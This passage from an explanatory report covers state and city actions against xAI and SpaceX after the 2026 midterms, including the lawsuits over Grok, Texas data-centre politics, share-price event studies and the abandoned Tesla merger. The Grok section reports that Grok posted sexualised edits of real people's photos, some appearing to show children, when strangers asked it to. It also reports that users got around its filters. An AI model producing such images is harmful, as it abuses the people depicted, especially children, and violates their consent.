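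Local governments are a weaker obstacle in Texas than in many other states. In May, Hill County, south of Dallas, apparently became the first Texas county to pause data-centre construction, according to Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026). Texas counties generally have no power to zone land, so such pauses may not survive a lawsuit. Cities can zone land, but xAI could avoid their rules by building outside city limits.

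A moratorium would limit xAI's future growth but not reduce its present capacity. It would also stop competitors from building in Texas, where developers plan to put about a quarter of the country's new AI infrastructure. That could benefit a company that already had sites elsewhere, but xAI wanted to expand next in Texas, and its alternative near Memphis is the subject of a federal lawsuit.

### The Grimes County chip plant

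In August Abbott announced that SpaceX would spend $16.8 billion on a semiconductor plant in Grimes County, northwest of Houston, and create 3,000 jobs. The investment is almost as large as SpaceX's 2025 revenue. The company wants to make its own chips, which would reduce its dependence on outside suppliers, but a new chip plant usually takes years to reach full production.

Hinojosa's moratorium would not stop the plant, because the plant is a factory, not a data centre. It is less clear whether her promise to end subsidies for data-centre companies would apply, because xAI both runs data centres and would use the plant's chips. Texas has two main incentives for projects of this kind. One is a state fund that gives grants to semiconductor companies. The other is a programme that cuts a manufacturer's school property taxes for ten years if the governor, the state comptroller and the local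 school district approve.

Hinojosa's influence over any incentives depends on what SpaceX signs before she takes office. A signed agreement is a contract, so the state could not drop it merely because the governor changed. She could refuse to approve a new one, but she would have to justify to Grimes County putting 3,000 jobs at risk.

### Musk's messages and Starlink's grants

Hinojosa is suing the governor's office, which she will soon run, for 1,374 pages of Abbott's communications with Musk. The office had released them with large parts blacked out. Once she is governor, she could drop the office's appeal against the October ruling in her favour and release the pages herself. SpaceX could still object to the release of trade secrets, because Texas law lets companies defend confidential information in government files.

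The messages might show whether Musk asked for help with data centres, the chip plant or public land, or they might be mostly scheduling and pleasantries. If Abbott's office was right to call the lawsuit a "sham", releasing the messages would do Musk little harm.

Nathan Johnson, the Democrat elected attorney general, has promised to scrutinise the state broadband grants awarded to Starlink. Texas and other states subsidise internet access in remote areas, where satellites can be much cheaper than cable. The comptroller's office runs the grant programme. As attorney general, Johnson could demand documents, but to recover money already awarded he would have to sue and show that the company obtained it dishonestly. The grants matter to xAI only indirectly, because Starlink's profits help pay for xAI's data centres.

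### Talarico's offer

On election night James Talarico, whom Musk had spent about $212 million trying to defeat, told supporters that the result sent a message to "every trillionaire mega-donor", apparently referring to Musk. He was friendlier afterwards, praising Musk as a "great business leader" and proposing that the two cooperate on technology, which Basu took as a hint of a truce. Musk, who had claimed in October that Talarico "hates Texas", replied, "Nice of him to say that."

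Musk and Talarico both have reasons to get along. SpaceX and Tesla employ many Texans, and Musk will need Democratic votes in Congress. But as a US senator, Talarico will have no say over state permits, so he can't get xAI a grid connection. Hinojosa can do more to help or hurt Musk, and she has made no comparable offer.

### Data centres in orbit

As the results came in, Musk joked on X that data centres in space were "looking pretty appealing right now". A satellite needs no air permit from Mississippi and no connection to the Texas grid, so SpaceX's planned orbital data centres would avoid much of the opposition xAI faces on the ground. But the earliest SpaceX hopes to start launching them is 2028, and the first ones will be small next to Colossus, so xAI will need sites on the ground and permission to power them for at least the next few years. Replacing one gigawatt would take about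 three square kilometres of solar panels at 25% efficiency, plus large radiators, because a satellite can shed heat only by radiating it away. SpaceX would need federal licences to launch all of this, and it could not easily repair failed chips.

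## State and city action over Grok

State attorneys general enforce their own states' laws and can sue xAI without federal approval. On 1 December 2026, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued the company and Musk himself over sexual images of real children that Grok had allegedly made. Virginia and Oregon had filed similar suits eight days earlier. All three attorneys general are Democrats, but the dispute began in January, when officials from both parties demanded that xAI stop Grok from producing such images.

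### New Mexico's lawsuit

Torrez filed the 83-page complaint in a state court in Santa Fe. *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (Faisal, 2026) lists the defendants as Musk, SpaceX, X and three other companies, including SpaceX Super Intelligence, the newest name for xAI's business.

According to the complaint, Grok made dozens of sexualised images of New Mexicans, both adults and children, without their knowledge or consent. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026) describes how the state says this happened on X: a user posted a photo of herself or her child, a stranger replied with an instruction to Grok, and Grok publicly posted a sexualised version. This matters legally because it means Grok both made and published the image.

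New Mexico is suing under its Unfair Practices Act, which bans deceptive and unfair business practices. It argues that the defendants released Grok without adequate safeguards while advertising that it would make "spicy" content that rival models would not produce. It also accuses them of failing to enforce age checks and of training Grok on children's data and photos from X, according to The Express Tribune's *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026; the headline omits "New"). Torrez also calls the result a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community.

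Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) reports that the state wants the court to ban the practices permanently, make the defendants give up their profits, order steps to end the nuisance, and impose a $5,000 penalty for each wilful violation. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted only images and the state proved 90, the maximum would be $450,000. If it counted each New Mexican whom the companies had misled about Grok's safety, and there were, say, 100,000 of them, the maximum would be $500 million.

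New Mexico seems to have named Musk personally because it believes the warnings reached him. According to Faisal, the state alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly told xAI and Musk that Grok was prone to making such material, even when nobody had asked for it, and that management dismissed or ignored the warnings. Because running a company does not by itself make an executive liable for what it does, the state will probably have to show that Musk took part in decisions about Grok's safeguards, or knew of the problem and could have fixed it. The state's announcement did not say when the warnings came, but a lawsuit lets the state demand internal emails and question witnesses under oath.

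Neither Musk nor the companies had answered the suit by 3 December. In January Musk denied knowing of any naked images of minors. His denial could still be true, since an executive can receive a general warning without knowing of a particular image. He has also said Grok is programmed to refuse illegal requests.

### How Grok came to make the images

xAI marketed Grok from the start as a chatbot that would answer "spicy questions" other AI systems rejected. Its published system prompt, the standing instructions that guide the model, told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor. Virginia quotes both in its lawsuit, according to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. xAI's image and video tool, Grok Imagine, also had a "Spicy" mode that turned AI-generated pictures into sexualised clips.

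In December 2025 the company let every user generate and edit images. Users could tag Grok under another person's photo on X and ask it to alter the picture, and by early January many were using it to undress people in photos.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made the best-known estimate of the scale. Its researchers examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had made. They estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to show children, according to Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. The figure of 23,000 is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by a fifth in either direction. Judging the age of a computer-generated person by eye adds uncertainty,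 and not every sexualised image is illegal. Still, the true number would have to be far lower to make much difference to the states' case.

xAI made two changes that month. After Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok, it stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images. Virginia argues that this "simply made that generation profitable". On 14 January X announced technical measures to stop Grok's account there from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Users could still do so through Grok's separate app and website, according to Virginia, which calls X's January statements about the changes misleading.

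xAI blames the users. In a statement responding to the Virginia and Oregon suits, it said they had deliberately broken its terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said that it had tightened its protections promptly, that its software now screens every request before Grok makes an image and checks every result afterwards, and that it reports offenders to the police. In July it sued one of them, according to Maruf, in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*.

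Oregon says Grok lacked the filters xAI describes, as well as proper testing before release and outside assessment. The two accounts may describe different periods, since xAI's statement is about how Grok works now and the states are mainly suing over how it worked last winter. Better filters today would help xAI argue that a court order is unnecessary, but they would not excuse earlier violations.

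xAI's reports to the authorities are also in dispute. Oregon says that xAI has filed more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children since 2025, and that fewer than a tenth of them initially contained enough information to act on. Reports from xAI and X together rose from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. Oregon treats that increase of 88% as evidence of weak safeguards. It could also mean that the companies were looking harder, and the totals cover everything on X, not just Grok's images.

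### The other attorneys general

California acted first. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January and two days later sent xAI a cease and desist letter ordering it to stop the creation and distribution of the images, according to Axios' *California orders Musk's xAI to stop allowing fake sexualized images of minors* (2026). Bonta cited state laws on sexual deepfakes, child sexual abuse material and unfair competition, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. The letter is a warning, and Bonta would have to go to court to enforce it. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, opened her own investigation on 15 January, according to The Center Square's *California, Arizona launch investigations into Grok*.

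Later in January, 35 attorneys general signed a joint letter to xAI. They asked how the company would stop Grok from making the images, delete existing ones, act against the users responsible and let everyone on X block Grok from editing their posts, according to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*. Signers included the Republican attorneys general of Utah, Idaho, Kansas and Oklahoma. Torrez and Oregon's Dan Rayfield also signed, about ten months before they sued.

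Baltimore was the first of the governments discussed here to go to court. On 24 March it sued xAI under the city's consumer-protection ordinance, becoming the largest city to sue the company over deepfakes, according to *Baltimore sues Elon Musk’s xAI over Grok sexual ‘deepfakes’* (Stempel, 2026). The city asked for penalties, refunds to consumers, the company's profits from the alleged violations and an order to stop them (City of Baltimore, 2026).

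Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November, each in its own state court. Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones mainly argues that the companies told consumers they had safeguards that they did not have or did not enforce. He wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. Oregon Attorney General Dan Rayfield makes the same argument but adds that the companies hid known risks and behaved "unconscionably", a legal term for grossly unfair dealing. He puts Oregon's claim at more than $1 million, without naming a total, and wants a jury trial.

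All three states sued SpaceX as well as its AI subsidiary, so the parent company could be directly responsible for any penalty. SpaceX will probably reply that it did not own xAI until February, after the worst of the episode. The states would then need to show that SpaceX took on xAI's liabilities or that the violations continued under its ownership. Later tests that got sexualised images out of Grok could therefore be stronger evidence against SpaceX than the January figures.

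Grok has also led to private lawsuits. The law firm Lieff Cabraser's *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis* (2026) describes a class action on behalf of children who say users made sexual images of them with Grok. Unlike the states, these plaintiffs can seek compensation for their own injuries.

### The New York City Council

New York's city council took up AI safety more broadly and got xAI to answer questions in public. In mid-September its speaker, Julie Menin, asked the heads of xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to take part in a hearing. Stan (2026) reports in *'These firms owe it to the public'* that only Meta accepted by the deadline. Menin then authorised subpoenas for the other four, to go out on the morning of 28 September. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed on 27 September to appear. xAI had not replied, so Menin served it with the subpoena, the first she had issued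 as speaker.

The subpoena ordered Musk or another representative to testify on 5 October. The other four companies appeared that day, but xAI did not. Menin called its absence a "direct violation of the subpoena" and said the council would go to court, according to Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026). The council could have asked the New York State Supreme Court, a trial court, to order xAI to comply. Eight days after the missed hearing, CNBC reported that SpaceX had agreed to testify.

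On 16 October it sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager of global government affairs. Menin said she had used Grok to create a sexualised image of herself within seconds, and asked how that was possible if Grok had "strict controls". Castillo Madrid answered that the safety team "could look into that specific instance", according to The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’* (2026). Menin called the testimony "simply unacceptable".

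Menin's test suggests that, nine months after the January changes, at least one version of Grok would still sexualise a picture of a real person on request. This does not necessarily contradict xAI, which later said only that Grok was designed to refuse "explicit" images of real people.

The council also heard from Devin Kim, a former employee who says xAI fired him for raising concerns about Grok. He testified that only three of the company's 200 technical employees worked on safety training while he was there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. Kim is in a dispute with the company, and his count may leave out employees who worked on safety in other roles, such as building image filters. Castillo Madrid said under oath that she did not know about his dismissal or his allegations. Staff records could show how many employees worked on safety,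 and a state suing xAI could ask for them.

The council cannot fine xAI for giving poor answers, but it can pass city laws. One of Menin's bills would bar companies from selling or deploying an AI system in New York unless an outside body had validated it and a person could switch it off. Another would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law. The council's technology committee has also prepared follow-up letters.

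### Before and after the election

The table sets each government's action against the vote on 3 November.

| Action | Date in 2026 | Timing | Furthest step reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 14 January | 9½ months before | Investigation and order to stop |
| Arizona | 15 January | 9½ months before | Investigation |
| Letter from 35 attorneys general | Late January | 9 months before | Demands sent to xAI |
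| Baltimore | 24 March | 7 months before | Lawsuit filed |
| New York City | 28 September | 5 weeks before | Testimony on 16 October; bills pending |
| Virginia and Oregon | 23 November | 3 weeks after | Lawsuits filed |
| New Mexico | 1 December | 4 weeks after | Lawsuit filed |

There is little reason to think that the election result caused the three state lawsuits that followed it. Voters had elected Torrez, Rayfield and Jones before 2026, and an 83-page complaint usually takes longer than four weeks to prepare. The attorneys general may have waited until after the vote to avoid looking partisan, though none has said so. The election could matter more for later cases, since newly elected Democratic attorneys general, including the one in Texas, could bring similar suits next year.

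### What a federal law could change

A federal law that pre-empted state AI rules could stop these cases, narrow them or have no effect on them, depending on its wording. The states are suing mostly under general consumer-protection laws, which apply to chatbots as they do to other products. A law that overrode only state rules written specifically for AI would not affect claims under those laws. The FRONTIER Act's pre-emption clause is narrower still, because it covers only catastrophic risks.

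xAI has already attacked an AI-specific law by another route. In April it sued Colorado over a 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems, arguing that the law violates its constitutional rights, according to Woodruff (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*. That argument would be harder to make against a general ban on misleading consumers.

If Congress used broader wording and barred states from regulating the design or testing of AI models, xAI could argue that a lawsuit over missing filters is a form of regulation. Oregon's complaint about inadequate testing and New Mexico's request for steps to end the nuisance would be the most vulnerable to that argument, because a judge might have to decide how xAI should build Grok. Virginia's case would be safer, because a court can decide whether a company told the truth about its safeguards without deciding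 which safeguards it should have had.

Congress would also have to decide what happens to existing lawsuits. Courts generally assume that a new law does not end liability for past conduct unless Congress clearly says so. In 2005, Congress told courts to dismiss many of the lawsuits pending against gun makers. Without such a clause, xAI might avoid a state order about Grok's future design but still owe penalties for what happened last winter. The new Democratic majorities are unlikely to pass a law that ends cases brought by their own party's attorneys general.

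Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, may be more useful to xAI. It protects websites from most state lawsuits over material that other people provide. xAI could argue that users provided the photos and the instructions, and that it is no more responsible than a site where people post pictures. But the protection does not cover material that a company helped to create, and Grok generated these images. Courts have not settled how the law applies to AI output. Whatever they decide, Section 230 would give xAI little protection for its own statements about how safe Grok was.

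## How investors reacted

Shares in SpaceX and Tesla began falling on election night, and the two companies lost about $460 billion in market value in two days. Part of the loss was specific to Musk's companies, and part came from a wider sell-off in AI shares. SpaceX and Tesla had regained most of it by early December, but they lost roughly another $220 billion on 7 December after calling off merger talks that investors had feared Democrats would obstruct.

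### Share prices after the vote

SpaceX closed at $141.31 on election day and Tesla at $398.50. *SpaceX Declines 6%, Tesla Falls 5%* (Moadel, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that both stocks fell in after-hours trading after forecasters projected that Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat, would win re-election in Georgia. Before the market opened on 4 November, SpaceX was down 6% and Tesla 5%. (A summary of the same article gives 8% and 6%, probably from a different time that morning.) Relatively few people trade before the market opens, so premarket prices are a rough guide to how the stocks will trade that day.

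Both stocks had recovered some of their losses by the close, when SpaceX was down 3.8% and Tesla about 3%. The wider market rose, with the S&P 500 up 1.6% and the Dow Jones up 3%, its biggest gain after a midterm since 1982, according to Kiplinger's *Dow Rallies 1,569 Points on Midterm Relief*.

The wider market fell on 5 November, with the Nasdaq down 5% and the Dow down more than 1,800 points (Compton, 2026, *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns*). Tesla was down 11% and SpaceX almost 9%, apparently during trading (УНН, 2026, *SpaceX і Tesla нарощують збитки на тлі перемоги демократів*). Together with the previous day's losses, falls of that size come to about $450 billion, close to the $460 billion that Basu reported for the two days. Both shares rebounded on Friday 6 November.

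| When | SpaceX | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November, before the market opened | −6% | −5% |
| 4 November, close | −3.8% | about −3% |
| 5 November, apparently during trading | almost −9% | −11% |
| 7 December, close | −2.9% | −10.4% |

Each change is from the previous trading day's close.

Before the election, SpaceX was worth about $1.9 trillion and Tesla about $1.57 trillion. By the close on 4 December, SpaceX was worth about $1.79 trillion and Tesla nearly $1.62 trillion, according to *Tesla, SpaceX won't merge after failing to agree to terms* (Berkowitz, 2026). A month after the vote, SpaceX was still down roughly 6%, but Tesla was up 3%.

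### What the fall can show

Economists use event studies to separate the effect of a company's own news on its share price from the effect of the wider market. They estimate how much the price would have changed without the news, given how the market moved, and subtract that from the actual change. The simplest approach is to assume the share would have matched an index.

| | 4 November | 5 November |
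|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | −3.8% | about −9% |
| Nasdaq | +1.4% | −5% |
| Difference | −5.2 points | about −4 points |
| Difference in dollars | $99 billion | about $73 billion |

On this estimate, SpaceX lost about $172 billion more than it would have by matching the Nasdaq, out of a total loss of nearly $240 billion. But shares in young technology companies often swing more than the index. If SpaceX normally moves one and a half times as far as the Nasdaq, the market's fall explains most of the loss on 5 November, and the part specific to SpaceX falls to about $27 billion. The figure for 4 November rises slightly, to $112 billion.

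The choice of index matters even more. A fund that tracks chip makers fell 2.8% on 4 November, so SpaceX fell only one percentage point more than chip shares that day, a difference of about $19 billion. The election may well have caused the fall in chip shares too. If so, investors were mostly marking down AI companies in general, and Musk's half a billion dollars in donations contributed little to SpaceX's fall.

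SpaceX had been trading for only about 100 days, too few to be sure how much its daily return usually differs from the Nasdaq's. If that difference has a standard deviation of three points and follows a bell curve, SpaceX would trail the Nasdaq by 5.2 points or more about one day in 24. With a standard deviation of two points, that would happen about one day in 200, and with four points, about one day in ten. The fall was therefore unusual but not extraordinary. Its timing, on the first trading day after the vote, is better evidence of a link than its size.

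The calculation could also understate the election's effect, since prices respond only to what investors did not expect. If investors had already given a Democratic sweep a 50% chance, half of its cost was in the price before the election, and the full cost would be about twice what the event study finds.

None of this shows what investors thought about xAI, which has no share price of its own. xAI made up a fifth of the combined company's value when it merged with SpaceX in February. If that proportion was the same in November, a $99 billion loss in SpaceX's market value could mean that investors cut their valuation of xAI by 26% and left the rest of the company unchanged, or that they cut their valuation of rockets and Starlink by 6.5% and left xAI unchanged.

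Other events also moved prices. AI shares had already dragged the S&P 500 down 1.2% on 22 October, its worst day since July, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026). Late that month, restrictions from SpaceX's public offering expired and more than a billion of its shares became eligible for sale. Extra selling can push a price down. On 4 November the chip maker AMD reported better results than expected, oil fell 7.7% and bond yields dropped. AI shares were still falling on 19 November because investors feared the boom was over, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026). SpaceX's lower value in December therefore can't simply be attributed to the election.

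### The reasons analysts gave

Analysts attributed the share losses to limits on data centres, tighter AI rules, the risk to government contracts and the merger. The evidence is strongest for data-centre limits. Keith Parker, a strategist at the investment bank UBS, expected state regulation of data centres to have the biggest effect on shares, and noted that most voters in exit polls opposed new ones in their communities. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 9.9% on 4 November, and the data-centre operator Applied Digital fell 6.7%. Both fell further than SpaceX, although Musk runs neither company. Reuters also cited data-centre limits to explain the next day's losses, in *SpaceX, Tesla extend losses as midterm results cloud data center, merger outlook* (2026), published by CNA.

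But Microsoft and Amazon, two of the biggest builders of data centres, each rose more than 6% on 4 November. Investors may have worried most about companies whose growth depends on sites they have yet to build. xAI, which is searching for land in Texas, is in that position.

Hindustan Times' *Musk feels brunt of Democrats' midterm win as Tesla, SpaceX shares fall* (2026) linked the premarket falls partly to fear of AI regulation. That explanation fits 5 November better than 4 November, when shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, gained 3.2%, even though federal rules on testing and liability would apply to Google as much as to xAI.

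Moadel pointed to closer scrutiny of SpaceX's national security work and contracts. SpaceX's latest results make that less of a threat than its 2025 accounts suggested. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Swings to $4.4 Billion Profit as Tesla Merger Review Continues* (2026) reports July to September revenue of $14.6 billion, up 161% on a year earlier, and a net profit of $4.4 billion. Musk has predicted that government work will soon fall below 5% of revenue. At the latest quarter's pace, SpaceX would take in about $58 billion a year, and 5% of that is $2.9 billion, which makes his prediction much more plausible.

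Tesla is mainly a carmaker, so its fall needs a different explanation. General Motors and Ford each rose about 2% on the morning Tesla fell 5%, which suggests investors were worried about Musk's politics, the merger or both. Basu mentions another possibility, that Democrats might derail a federal bill that would ease state safety restrictions on robotaxis, which Tesla is counting on.

SpaceX's prospectus had already warned investors about the inquiries into Grok's images and about possible licensing delays. US companies must disclose their main risks, and they tend to list many because a shareholder who was warned has a weaker case in court. A warning in a prospectus does not mean the company expects the problem to happen.

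### The proposed merger with Tesla

Musk confirmed on 20 October that SpaceX and Tesla were exploring a merger, and both companies' shares jumped, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk signals Tesla and SpaceX could merge* (2026). He called it a good idea but said he could not take part in the talks because of a conflict of interest. Each board had set up a special committee of directors to negotiate.

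Two days later Bloomberg reported that insiders wanted to announce a deal by mid-2027 so that it could close while Trump was president. Neither company would comment on the timing. *Insiders Reportedly Say Tesla-SpaceX Merger Must Close Before Trump Leaves Office* (Pearl, 2026) says the reason for the deadline is unclear. The most likely reason is that Trump's appointees run the agencies that would review the deal.

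A merger would have needed approval from several groups:

- **The special committees.** Both had to agree on terms and recommend them.
- **SpaceX's shareholders.** Musk has more than 80% of the votes, so this was close to a formality.
- **Tesla's shareholders.** Musk said the deal needed the support of half of all Tesla shares, including those whose owners don't vote. He owns 19% of them, according to the Associated Press' *Tesla and SpaceX call off merger talks* (2026). If he could vote his own shares, he would still need the owners of about 38% of the rest.
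- **Regulators.** The Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission reviews large mergers and can sue to stop one. Tesla does a lot of business in China, so regulators there might have had a say too.

Vikram Rai of the trading firm First New York told Bloomberg that Democrats might be able to slow a deal. Congress does not vote on mergers, and Trump could veto a law against one, but Democratic-led committees could subpoena the negotiating documents, question directors in public and press the agencies for a longer review. Anything they published could help Tesla shareholders who wanted to sue. A delay past January 2029 could leave the decision to the next administration. Democratic state attorneys general, soon including the one in Texas, could also sue under federal antitrust law, which lets states challenge mergers.

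Barclays estimated that Musk would hold 37% of the combined company's shares but 56% of the votes. He now has only about a fifth of the votes at Tesla, so its other shareholders would have lost the ability to outvote him in the merger.

### How the talks ended

Merger talks between Tesla and SpaceX continued after the election. By 13 November they had reached ownership and oversight, and a deal seemed possible in December, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla-SpaceX Merger Talks Advance, December Announcement Possible* (2026). On 3 December, The News International's *Tesla and SpaceX reportedly prepare for merger announcement ahead of Christmas* (2026) described the talks as speeding up.

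Four days later both companies announced that they had failed to agree. Tesla said valuation was one of the points of disagreement, and SpaceX cited "price and other terms". Tesla's shares fell 10.4% that day to $368.12, below their price before Musk first spoke about the talks, according to Thesis9's *Why Did Tesla and SpaceX Call Off Their Merger?* (2026).

SpaceX would probably have paid for Tesla in its own shares, so the two sides had to agree on how many to give for each Tesla share. *Talks Fall Apart to Merge Tesla and SpaceX* (Landymore, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Tesla's shareholders were likely to want a premium of around 20%. The analyst Dan Ives thought a deal had to value Tesla at more than $475 a share, about 16% above its last price before the talks ended.

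Analysts at William Blair, an investment bank, listed the midterm results, SpaceX's defence work and Tesla's exposure to China among several factors that may have mattered. They thought the committees had probably concluded that regulators would be a problem. Neither company has mentioned politics, and the committees sped up after the election, which would be odd if the result had discouraged them.

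The election could have done some damage indirectly, through SpaceX's share price. On election day, one Tesla share was worth about 2.8 SpaceX shares. By 4 December it was worth roughly 3.1, so SpaceX would have had to give about 9% more of its own shares to pay the same premium. Garrett Nelson of CFRA Research told Reuters that this kind of shift had probably caused disagreement. But the long slide in AI shares could have caused the shift regardless of the election.

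The share price moves on 7 December, when the merger collapsed, also help explain the falls in November. SpaceX fell only 2.9% that day, so fear that Democrats might delay the merger can hardly account for its two-day loss of about 12% in November. That fear may explain more of Tesla's fall, though probably not all of it. If investors had thought the merger 60% likely until it collapsed, each ten-point drop in its chances would have lowered Tesla's shares by less than two percentage points. Tesla trailed the Nasdaq by about 4.4 points on 4 November, so the merger's chances would have had to drop by about 25 points to explain the whole gap. Yet that morning, traders on a prediction market still put the chance of an announcement by the end of June 2027 at 57.5%.

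A merger between SpaceX and Tesla would have given xAI another source of money. SpaceX's AI segment made $15.8 billion of capital investments from April to June alone, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX and Tesla Face Earnings After Heavy Capital Spending* (2026). One argument for the deal was that Tesla's cash could help pay for SpaceX's growth. But Tesla had less cash to spare than this argument implied, since analysts expected it to spend $4.5 billion more than it took in during the third quarter.

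xAI can still do business with Tesla as a separate company. Tesla has been moving its engineers from Anthropic's Claude to Grok 4.5 for programming, according to Bloomberg's October report as summarised by 董, in *报道：特斯拉和SpaceX的合并，马斯克要赶在特朗普任期内完成*. The two companies are also continuing to work together on their Texas chip plant.

Jon McNeill, a former Tesla executive, told CNBC that a deal might still happen in six months or so. The companies would need to form new committees and restart negotiations. If they reached terms by June 2027, they would have about 19 months to get approval from regulators and Tesla's shareholders before Trump left office.
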